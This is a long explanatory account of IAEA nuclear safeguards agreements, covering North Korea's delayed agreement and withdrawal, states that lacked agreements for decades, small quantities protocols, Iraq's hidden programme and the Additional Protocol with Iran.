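North Korea's main condition was that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The demand helped North Korea stall, but it also reflected long-standing concerns about an American attack. According to Brookings, the American defence secretary publicly warned North Korea in 1975 that the United States would consider using tactical nuclear weapons in response to an attack. A year later Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, said the United States had 700 atomic weapons in Korea. American and South Korean forces also held a yearly exercise, Team Spirit, often with hundreds of thousands of troops, which North Korea regarded as a rehearsal for invasion.

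By autumn 1991 the agreement's wording was no longer an obstacle. The IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) records that the Board approved the text on 12 September 1991, more than four months before North Korea signed it. In February 1992 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the two sides had agreed only minor amendments to the standard text (Hansard, 1992). He also explained that being a depositary did not entitle Britain to a copy of the agreement. Britain had seen the amendments only because it sat on the IAEA Board.

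North Korea therefore won almost no concessions on the terms of inspection, but it gained a good deal elsewhere. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide. He mainly wanted to persuade the collapsing Soviet Union to do the same, though he reportedly also ordered the removal of air-delivered weapons from South Korea. On 8 November the South Korean president, Roh Tae Woo, renounced nuclear weapons for his country, according to the National Security Archive (2017), and he later announced that none remained there. On 31 December the two Koreas signed a joint declaration that banned nuclear weapons, reprocessing and uranium enrichment on the peninsula.

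In December North Korea promised to sign its safeguards agreement once the United States confirmed that the weapons were gone. American diplomats quietly offered a meeting with a senior official in return for the signature. Bush visited Seoul in the first week of January 1992 and offered to cancel that year's Team Spirit once North Korea kept its promise. The South Korean government announced the cancellation on 7 January. Later that month Arnold Kanter, the third-ranking official in the State Department, met a senior North Korean party official in New York. North Korea signed on 30 January.

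In July 1991 Reginald Bartholomew, a US under secretary of state, argued against such a bargain. He said that if the United States rewarded North Korea for observing its existing NPT obligations, the treaty might as well be discarded, because others would expect rewards too. He thought a ban on reprocessing could justify a reward, since the NPT does not prohibit reprocessing. But Bush offered to cancel Team Spirit in return for the safeguards signature itself, which North Korea had owed for more than four years. North Korea could bargain over that signature because the safeguards agreement was separate from the treaty.

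### What the first inspections found

North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992, nearly four weeks before it was due. The report listed seven sites: the two that the IAEA already inspected, the 5 MW(e) reactor, the two unfinished reactors, a fuel fabrication plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea also declared 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Blix toured the sites that month, and his hosts offered IAEA officials a standing invitation to visit any site in the country, declared or not.

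Ad hoc inspections began in May, and inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from extracting it. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. If North Korea's account was true, the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel should all have matched, but from July 1992 it was clear that they did not. In *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix wrote that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. According to Fischer, the IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and must have extracted more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

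Inspectors working under the agreement took about three months to find a discrepancy that nobody could have looked for in the previous six years.

The next step was to analyse more waste, because the total amount would show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two undeclared structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had disguised with trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials had visited one of them on 14 September 1992, but had seen only the visible part of what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested it also had an underground floor. North Korea refused a second visit because the sites were military and the IAEA was relying on information from another country. Blix replied that military status did not exempt a site if the IAEA had reason to think it relevant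 to safeguards.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access to both sites under the special inspection clause, the IAEA's first attempt to use that clause for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, and on 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. Fischer says the Board gave North Korea three months to comply, but the IAEA's own account is the better authority.

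By then the bargain of January 1992 had broken down. The United States and South Korea had resumed the Team Spirit military exercise for 1993, which the American ambassador in Seoul called one of the biggest mistakes of US policy towards Korea. On 10 March North Korea cited the exercise, and the "state of semi war" that its supreme commander had ordered, as reasons for putting off the inspectors. Blix answered that neither could suspend the safeguards agreement. He was legally right, because the agreement contained no conditions about military exercises, although North Korea had signed it as part of a deal that included such conditions.

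On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that it had diverted no material. The Board reported both findings to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

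### Withdrawal and what was left of the agreement

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts until withdrawal from the NPT takes effect, three months after notice, so the IAEA told North Korea that its agreement still applied in full until June. On 11 June, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea then claimed a special status under which it decided how much inspection to accept. For the rest of 1993 it let inspectors maintain seals and cameras but not carry out full inspections. According to a United Nations document, Blix described the visits of June and August 1993 as "limited in nature", and by December he reported that such safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In its *Memorandum dated 20 April 1994 of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1994), North Korea complained that the United States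 and its allies were using full-scope inspections as a means of pressure.

The worst loss came in May 1994, when North Korea hurriedly discharged all 8,000 fuel rods from its 5 MW(e) reactor in a way that made the analysis the IAEA needed virtually impossible. If inspectors had been able to record and measure the rods as they came out, the IAEA could have determined whether they were the reactor's original load, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement. If they were a replacement, North Korea might have reprocessed the earlier load and hidden the plutonium. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, which held that this did not affect the safeguards agreement.

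In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, with IAEA inspectors monitoring on site, in return for two modern power reactors and fuel oil. It did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. The IAEA stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea, but never verified North Korea's May 1992 report.

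The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. That date makes sense only if the 1993 withdrawal notice had resumed with one day left to run. By the end of June North Korea had reprocessed the 8,000 rods, which gave it enough plutonium for four or five weapons. It reported its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

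There is still no official answer on whether the safeguards agreement ended. Carlson (2020), who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, writes in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that it lapsed when North Korea withdrew from the NPT, and that the 1977 agreement, which North Korea had only suspended, should then have revived. The 1977 agreement remains dormant. If revived, it would reopen the research reactor to inspection, but not the plants that made the plutonium. Carlson's conclusions assume that the withdrawal was valid. The NPT parties, the depositary governments and the Security Council have never issued an agreed statement on whether it was, and the IAEA says it cannot decide the question.

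The IAEA Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February 2003, a month after the announced withdrawal. That finding does not settle the dispute over North Korea's membership, because the country had expelled the inspectors before its membership was in doubt. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another freeze, but under an ad hoc arrangement rather than either safeguards agreement. They left in April 2009 and have not returned.

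### Whether one step would have made a difference

The 76 months between accession and entry into force had several causes.

| Period | Months | Why no agreement was in force | At Yongbyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1985 to June 1987 | 18 | Article III.4 allowed the time; the IAEA reportedly sent the wrong form | The 5 MW(e) reactor started |
| June 1987 to December 1988 | 18 | The IAEA allowed a second period | Construction of the reprocessing plant continued |
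| December 1988 to September 1991 | 33 | North Korea set political conditions | By its own account, North Korea extracted plutonium in 1990 |
| September 1991 to April 1992 | 7 | The text was ready, but North Korea waited for American concessions and then had to ratify | The reprocessing plant was still unfinished |

If inspection rights had come with accession, the IAEA could have had inspectors at Yongbyon when the reactor started. They would have known when the operators changed the fuel, which the IAEA tried and failed to establish in 1994. North Korea would also have had to give the IAEA the design of the reprocessing plant before any nuclear material went in.

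With a safeguards agreement in force, a refusal would also have been easier to act on. In 1993 the Board took seven weeks to go from Blix's request for a special inspection to a finding of breach. During the 58 months in which the agreement was overdue, the Board could not make such a finding, and North Korea's refusal could pass for slow negotiation. Even an agreement completed on time, in June 1987, would have put inspectors at the reactor about a year after it started, but well before the reprocessing of 1990.

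However, North Korea behaved no better once the agreement bound it. It refused access to the two sites, restricted the inspectors, destroyed the evidence in the reactor fuel and finally expelled everyone. The Security Council first responded to a formal finding of breach by inviting North Korea to comply. North Korea had rejected its first draft agreement as an attack on its sovereignty, so it would probably have resisted inspectors under any treaty, and the Council would have been no readier to act.

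Nobody outside North Korea knew what its government wanted in 1985, and Froscher calls its intentions a mystery that no amount of technical detail about the buildings could solve. If the government had already decided to build a bomb, immediate inspection rights would have brought the confrontation forward to 1986 or 1987, when the reactor had made little plutonium. If it was undecided, inspectors might have kept the plutonium accounted for while it made up its mind, and the years without them let it build up an asset to bargain with. Inspection rights from the start would have helped in both cases, so the two-step arrangement is partly to blame even if it did not cause the refusal.

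This argument assumes that North Korea would still have joined. It acceded to obtain reactors, and a treaty that opened Yongbyon to inspectors on the day of accession would have required much more of it. If it had stayed out, the IAEA would have kept its access to the two small facilities under the 1977 agreement, which was all the access it had until April 1992. But by acceding, North Korea promised to conclude a safeguards agreement, and when Bush withdrew American nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, other governments could hold it to that overdue promise.

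## States with little or no nuclear material: agreements missing for decades

In 1990, a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was the only NPT party with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement. Dozens of other parties also lacked an agreement, but they had little or nothing to inspect. Some of their agreements were overdue for far longer than North Korea's. Somalia joined the treaty in 1970 and brought its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) into force in April 2026.

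### How many parties had no agreement

About 37 non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT had no safeguards agreement in force in September 2005, and about 18 had none at the end of 2010. These counts are worked out from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), which lists the date each country's agreement took effect. For the 2005 count, 35 agreements took effect after that September, and four parties still had none in May 2023. Two of the 35 are excluded because they belong to Montenegro and the State of Palestine, which joined the treaty after September 2005.

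| Date | Non-nuclear-weapon parties with no CSA in force |
|---|---|
| June 1972 | at least 43 of 68 |
| September 2005 | about 37 |
| End of 2010 | about 18 |
| July 2015 | 11 |
| End of 2018 | 11 |
| May 2023 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 3 |
| June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 1 |

The number of states without an agreement in force appears not to fall between 2015 and 2018 because the IAEA's 2015 list left out Palestine, which had joined the treaty that February. The true figure for July 2015 was therefore probably 12, and it fell when Liberia's agreement took effect in December 2018. Seven more states brought agreements into force between September 2019 and March 2023, and Timor-Leste followed in 2024. After Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, only Equatorial Guinea remained, and the IAEA records no safeguards agreement of any kind with it.

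Some counts of states without a CSA are one higher because they include South Sudan. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four at the end of 2024, when the IAEA listed three. The Ban Monitor covers every state without nuclear weapons, including those outside the NPT. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has never joined the NPT, so Article III does not bind it and it has missed no deadline.

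The totals also depend on whether North Korea is counted. The yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 188 NPT parties with safeguards agreements in force at the end of 2024. Adding the three states without one makes 191 parties, a total that must include North Korea, whose agreement dates from 1992. The IAEA counts parties by the ratifications and accessions that governments have deposited, so it does not have to decide whether North Korea ever left the treaty.

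### Where the years went

Most of the late states agreed on a text with the IAEA and signed it, then took no further action for years, which a simple count of late states does not show.

| | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | Signed | In force | Years from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 1970 | 1972 | March 2026 | April 2026 | 56 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1976 | 1978 | June 2013 | June 2022 | 46 |
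| Guinea | 1985 | 1986 | December 2011 | 2026 | 41 |
| Timor-Leste | 2003 | 2004 | October 2009 | 2024 | 21 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1984 | 1986 | no | no | 42 so far |

Timor-Leste's agreement took effect about fifteen years after it was signed, Guinea's after more than fourteen years and Guinea-Bissau's after nine. Benin and Cabo Verde both signed in June 2005, and their agreements took effect in 2019 and 2022 respectively. The IAEA had finished its part in all these cases. The *Agreement between the Republic of Guinea-Bissau and the International Atomic Energy Agency* took effect only after Guinea-Bissau gave notice that it had met its statutory and constitutional requirements. Austria was late for the same reason in 1972, though only by months. Uruguay signed its agreement in 1971, and it took effect in 1976.

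The last stage, from signature to entry into force, can be short. Somalia signed its agreement on 23 March 2026, and it entered into force on 10 April, eighteen days later. The cabinet had already considered the agreement on 5 March, according to the state news agency report *Somali Cabinet Approves Major Diplomatic Agreements and IAEA Nuclear Safeguards* (Abdullahi 2026).

Weak government explains part of the delay. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991 and had no effective replacement for most of the next two decades, but the country's agreement was already nineteen years overdue when the government fell. Timor-Leste joined the NPT a year after independence, when it was still building its ministries.

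Small administrations still joined other treaties in the meantime. Equatorial Guinea acceded to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which deals with the theft of such material, in November 2003, when its safeguards agreement had been awaiting signature since 1986. Guinea-Bissau ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2008, the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in 2012 and the nuclear test-ban treaty in 2013, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. A government joins such a treaty by depositing one document, but a safeguards agreement takes several steps in Vienna and at home, and these countries faced that work after they had already received the diplomatic credit for joining the NPT. Two countries are limited evidence, but they suggest that requiring a separate second agreement itself caused some of the delay.

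These governments also had little reason to hurry. None was buying a reactor, so the supply rule in Article III.2 did not put pressure on them as it did on North Korea in 1985. The NPT sets no penalty for lateness, and small foreign ministries had many other matters to deal with besides reminders from the IAEA.

### What the IAEA does to help

The IAEA follows a plan of action that its General Conference set out in a 2000 resolution and that its staff update regularly. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General's yearly report to the conference, lists the plan's main elements. The Director General is to step up his efforts to conclude agreements, especially with states that have substantial nuclear activities. The IAEA and its member states are to provide the legal and technical knowledge that other governments lack, and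 to co-ordinate how they approach those governments.

The IAEA's outreach to these states consists of visits, seminars and meetings with diplomats. In the year to June 2025, IAEA staff visited Sierra Leone, took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and Solomon Islands, and held consultations in Geneva, New York and Vienna. The New York consultations matter because some of these states have no embassy in Vienna. A state can conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement without being an IAEA member, as Guinea-Bissau did. Somalia joined the IAEA in November 2024, and its agreement took effect seventeen months later.

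The plan offers help but no sanctions, and it gives priority to states with substantial nuclear activities, which none of the latecomers in the table have. Even so, the number of parties without an agreement fell from eleven at the end of 2018 to one in 2026. It is hard to tell how much the IAEA contributed to this decline, since each government completed its agreement for its own reasons and some had signed long before. Seminars probably helped most where the only remaining step was for an official to take the agreement to parliament.

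The IAEA Board approved a safeguards agreement for Equatorial Guinea on 13 June 1986, around the time it was due, but Equatorial Guinea never signed it. The Board later changed the terms on which it offers small states lighter inspection, which left the 1986 text out of date. It approved a new text in the year to June 2025.

### The small quantities protocol

The small quantities protocol (SQP) lightens the terms of a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) for states with little or no nuclear material. In June 2025, 99 states had an SQP in operation, more than half of all the states with a CSA. The protocol suspends most of the detailed rules in Part II of the CSA, which contains the state's reporting duties and the IAEA's inspection rights.

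To qualify, a state must stay below limits that INFCIRC/153, the standard text for CSAs, sets for other purposes: one kilogram of special fissionable material, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the state multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so 125 kilograms at 4% count as one kilogram. The state must also have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The limits for source material are generous, since the IAEA treats ten tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity.

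Corvana is an imaginary island state whose only nuclear material is the depleted uranium shielding in some hospital equipment. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 2000 with a small quantities protocol based on the IAEA's original 1974 standard text. The protocol suspended Corvana's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to send inspectors to check that the shielding was all it had. Corvana still had to report its imports and exports of nuclear material once a year. If it had decided in 2010 to build a reactor, it would not have had to tell the IAEA until six months before the first fuel went in, when the building might have been nearly complete.

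The original text therefore left the IAEA relying on Corvana's word that it qualified for the protocol. In September 2005 the Board of Governors decided this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text, which requires a state to send the initial report and allows inspectors to come and check it. A state that decides to build a nuclear facility must tell the IAEA at once and can no longer use the protocol.

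Two Gulf states show why the change mattered. The United Arab Emirates began building its first nuclear power reactor in 2012, and in July 2015 the IAEA still listed it with an SQP on the original text. The Emirates had also accepted an Additional Protocol, whose wider access gave the IAEA other ways to follow the project, but the SQP would have given the same latitude to a state without one. Saudi Arabia's CSA took effect in January 2009 with an original-text SQP, more than three years after the Board had called that text a weakness. The Saudi government kept the SQP until 2024, even though it was planning a nuclear power programme.

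### One letter for each state

The IAEA Board could change the standard text of the small quantities protocol (SQP) on its own authority, but not the protocols already in force. Each SQP is part of a treaty between one state and the IAEA, and neither side can change it alone. The Board therefore authorised the Director General to exchange letters with every state that had the original text. Each government had to agree to stricter terms with no obvious benefit to itself.

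Many states were slow to adopt the revised text. According to the status lists, 41 states still had the original text in July 2015, ten years after the decision, and 22 had it in May 2023. By June 2025, 13 still had it, while 86 had the revised text. This repeated the problem of 1970 on a smaller scale. A government had to promise an agreement, then conclude it, and then, when the IAEA found a fault in the standard terms, conclude the correction separately.

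### What the IAEA can say about these states

Each year the IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions, its findings on whether states have kept their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them. Leaving aside the nuclear-weapon states and the three countries outside the NPT with item-specific agreements, the results were these:

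| Position at the end of 2024 | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| CSA and Additional Protocol, full evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Other CSAs | 92 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| CSA with an original-text SQP | 15 | None |
| NPT party with no CSA | 3 | None |

For a party with no CSA, the IAEA says only that it could not draw any safeguards conclusions, which means it has found neither a breach nor compliance. IAEA staff can still read the press, buy satellite images and look at what exporters report, but they have no declaration from the state to compare with this information and no right to inspect. If the IAEA heard a rumour about such a state, it could ask the government for an explanation but would have no agreement under which to insist on one.

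The 15 states with original-text protocols used to receive a conclusion like other states. According to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, all of them received one for 2023, but none did for 2024. The IAEA had warned about the old text in its report for 2022. In its 2025 report to the General Conference, the IAEA explains that the old text significantly affects its ability to reach a sound conclusion, and that too much time has passed since 2005 to continue as before.

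These states have broken no rule, since they concluded the CSA that Article III requires, with a protocol that the Board approved. But in the published results they now look the same as a party that never concluded an agreement. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that it noted this "with concern", and urged the states to update their protocols or give them up.

The new policy may be working. The number of states on the old text fell by about two and a half a year between July 2015 and May 2023, and by about four a year over the next two years. The states that moved in 2024 included Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone, which accepted the revised text, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, which gave up their protocols. The numbers are small, and the IAEA was pressing these governments anyway, but states on the old text did risk losing a yearly finding. The IAEA had no similar leverage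 over Somalia or Equatorial Guinea, which had never received one.

### Whether the delays did any harm

A country with no reactor, fuel plant or nuclear engineers cannot make a bomb, and the IAEA would gain little by sending inspectors to Timor-Leste when they could be checking plutonium in Japan. The supply rule in Article III.2 adds protection if a state without a safeguards agreement later decides to build a nuclear industry, because it must conclude an agreement with the IAEA before it can import the nuclear material and equipment.

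Equatorial Guinea may become a test of that rule. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the country has signed a memorandum with Russia on peaceful nuclear energy. The two countries will set up working groups on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and Russia will train specialists. Such memoranda often come to nothing. If this one leads to a reactor, Russia must require safeguards before it ships the fuel, which would give Equatorial Guinea a practical reason to sign the agreement that was due in 1986.

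The IAEA does not check whether exporters follow the supply rule, and the rule does nothing about a state that builds its own nuclear facilities, as North Korea did. The belief that states with overdue agreements had nothing to inspect was also untested, because those states had not submitted the initial reports that would have supported it.

Not every late state stayed harmless. Syria ratified the NPT in 1969, but its CSA took effect only in May 1992, about twenty years late. The Board later found it in non-compliance over a suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The delay did not cause this, because the agreement had been in force for fifteen years by then. But someone assessing the late parties in 1980 could easily have judged Syria harmless.

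The missing agreements in these countries have probably done almost no direct harm. The stronger complaint is that, with dozens of parties overdue in the late 1980s, other governments could learn nothing about North Korea from its lateness alone. Britain's minister could simply recite the time limits, and the IAEA could grant North Korea a second eighteen months. North Korea is not known to have cited the other late parties as an excuse, and it probably did not need to, since nobody was treating a missed deadline as an emergency.

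The record since 2005 suggests that tolerating late agreements weakened the deadline but not the duty to conclude one. Of the roughly 37 parties with no agreement in force in September 2005, all but Equatorial Guinea have since concluded one, though nobody could punish them for refusing. Only two states have joined the treaty since then, and both missed the eighteen-month deadline, Montenegro by more than three years and Palestine by about six. Palestine's disputed statehood may have delayed its agreement, but Montenegro had no such difficulty. Neither state was penalized.

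## The Additional Protocol and Iran: widening inspectors' rights by further agreements

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) took effect on 29 February 1972, one day before the NPT's deadline, and for nearly two decades the IAEA reported nothing wrong there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a nuclear weapon for years.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

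In the 1980s IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its reactors. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq was also building a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to separate uranium isotopes with giant magnets. The IAEA's accounts balanced throughout because they did not include the uranium used in this enrichment work.

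Iraq's CSA covered that uranium, since it applied to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. But routine inspections went only to the agreed strategic points in declared facilities. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information about where to look and had never requested one at an undeclared site.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract uranium from its declared, safeguarded fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could notice the loss. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted this work, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995.

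### Inspection without a negotiated agreement

On 3 April 1991, about five weeks after the fighting stopped, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind a state without its consent. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear material and equipment. The Council asked the IAEA to immediately inspect the declared sites and any others that a new UN commission named. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April because the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance, and the first IAEA team arrived in mid-May. The UN and Iraq exchanged letters about the inspectors' immunities and movements, but the right to inspect came from the resolution.

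The inspectors therefore began work about six weeks after the Council acted, but they had to struggle for access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as inspectors photographed lorries carrying parts of the enrichment equipment. In August the Council demanded unrestricted access to all areas, records and vehicles, but in September Iraq held a team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents they had found. Inspectors went on to dismantle most of the programme. They left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

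The Council could impose these terms because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and no permanent member was willing to veto the resolution. For every other state, the IAEA had to work within its existing agreements or persuade governments to sign new ones.

### Whether a CSA covers what a state leaves out

A state's declaration is correct if the listed material exists in the stated amounts, and complete if the list leaves nothing out. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, governments and lawyers argued over whether a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) entitled the IAEA to check for completeness or only for correctness.

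The case for completeness starts from the second paragraph of INFCIRC/153, the standard text for CSAs. It gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, which includes hidden material. The special inspection clause also supports this reading, because the IAEA would have little use for it if it had to accept every declaration as complete. The committee that wrote the text in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to confine inspection to reported material. In March 1995 the Board of Governors confirmed that safeguards under a CSA should verify both "correctness and completeness".

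Early practice supported this reading. When South Africa brought its CSA into force in September 1991, IAEA members asked the Director General to verify that the country's list of nuclear material was complete. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they wished, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. In the same period, the IAEA used its CSA with North Korea to pursue undeclared plutonium.

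Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, has argued the opposite, that the CSA did not give the IAEA the job of looking for undeclared material. INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of material, and the IAEA's technical conclusion is a figure for the material unaccounted for in each accounting zone. The IAEA may apply safeguards to all material only "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and those terms mostly give inspectors access to declared places. On this view, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol because the IAEA did not already have that job.

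The broader reading fits the text and its drafting better. Joyner's last point shows that the IAEA is short of tools, not that it lacks authority. The agency can have a duty to look for hidden material but few means of finding it, which is why its yearly finding for a state with only a CSA covers only declared material.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

In 1993 the IAEA's staff began a review called Programme 93+2, because they hoped to finish it in two years, before the 1995 NPT conference. They sorted their proposals by legal basis. Some, such as taking environmental samples in places already open to inspectors, needed no new authority, and the Board approved them in June 1995. Others went beyond what states had agreed to, so a committee of member states negotiated a model text for them, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol.

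| | Under a CSA | What the protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reports where nuclear material is present | Research on enrichment, reprocessing and other fuel-cycle work that uses no nuclear material |
| Buildings | The design of each nuclear facility | The use and contents of every building on the site |
| Mining | Little beyond some exports and imports | The location and capacity of uranium mines and concentration plants |
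| Equipment | No regular reports | The manufacture and export of listed items, such as parts for centrifuges |
| Where inspectors may go | Mainly strategic points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations and, to take environmental samples, any place that the IAEA names |
| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site |

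These visits are called complementary access. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory then examines for particles of uranium or plutonium. Even particles too small to see can show how highly enriched the uranium is, so a state may not be able to hide what it did in a building by emptying it. At Tuwaitha, the protocol would have let inspectors ask to enter the other buildings.

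Industrial states again obtained limits on the IAEA's rights. The IAEA may not check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically" and must normally have a reason for each visit. Outside declared sites, the visit generally has to be for resolving a question or an inconsistency. A state can arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets or information useful to weapons makers. If the state cannot give access to a location the IAEA wants to sample, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means.

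The Board could not change existing agreements on its own, so every government had to sign an Additional Protocol and, in many cases, take it through parliament. The Board later faced the same limit with the small quantities protocols.

The Board can, however, amend the lists of equipment and activities in the protocol's annexes without a new signature. It acts on the advice of a group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later. A state that accepts the protocol therefore agrees in advance that the Board may lengthen those lists, but not that it may widen the inspectors' access.

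### Which states have accepted it

By 30 June 2025, 144 states had brought an Additional Protocol into force, according to the IAEA. Another 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force. The 144 were 138 states with CSAs, the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The 47 were therefore Israel, Pakistan and 45 states with CSAs, including North Korea, Iran, Brazil and Argentina.

The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had brought protocols into force that year together with their CSAs. This raised the number of states with protocols in force to at least 146. Neither country had previously had a safeguards agreement, so the number of states with an agreement but no protocol did not fall.

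Once a state has an Additional Protocol, IAEA staff must still study the state's whole nuclear programme before the agency can draw the broader conclusion, its fullest yearly finding. According to the European Union, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others.

For states with the broader conclusion, IAEA staff work out each technical route by which the state could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long it would take. They treat two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term, and they pay closer attention to shorter routes and more sensitive material. For steps that might take place in secret, they rely particularly on complementary access under the Additional Protocol and on analysis at headquarters. By June 2025 they had prepared or updated plans for 45 states under the latest version of this method. In almost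 all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, so the wider rights have not meant more inspections for most governments.

### Whether Article III makes the protocol compulsory

Article III requires the safeguards agreement to accord with the IAEA's Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". Governments that want the protocol to be compulsory can argue that this system has developed since 1970 and that the duty develops with it. On this view, a state whose agreement does not enable the IAEA to detect hidden material no longer provides the verification the article is meant to secure. The European Union comes close to this position, describing a CSA together with an Additional Protocol as the "current verification standard" under the NPT.

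Many non-aligned states answer that Article III obliges them to conclude a CSA, which they have done, and that anything further is a voluntary confidence-building measure. The NPT parties accepted much of this in the final document of their 2010 review conference, which described concluding a protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State" and the protocol itself as a legal obligation only once it is in force.

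Brazil has given several reasons for staying out of the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarming. Brazil also points to the controls it already accepts. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, ABACC, and both accept IAEA safeguards under a single CSA between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge technology, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant inspectors could see. Its navy has long been working to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

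The demand for disarmament first is a bargaining position, since a protocol would be just as useful for detecting hidden material while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. The argument based on ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency, is stronger. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made a protocol a condition for receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it temporarily accepted an IAEA-approved regional accounting system as a substitute.

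The legal case for reading the Additional Protocol as voluntary is stronger. If the Article III duty grew with each decision of the IAEA Board, the Board's 35 member governments could increase the obligations of every NPT party. The IAEA's reports also treat the two agreements differently. They list the parties that have yet to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement "pursuant to Article III", but do not mention the treaty when they list states without a protocol.

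### Iran's protocol, signed but never ratified

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and brought its CSA into force on 15 May 1974, about two years late. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's working rules with the IAEA then required it to submit design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building the plant in secret did not in itself violate the agreement. Inspectors soon found undeclared nuclear material and experiments, which did violate it. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

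Britain, France and Germany also persuaded Iran to accept the Additional Protocol. Iran signed it on 18 December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol within days. Because Iran had never brought the protocol into force, it could end inspectors' wider access without leaving any agreement.

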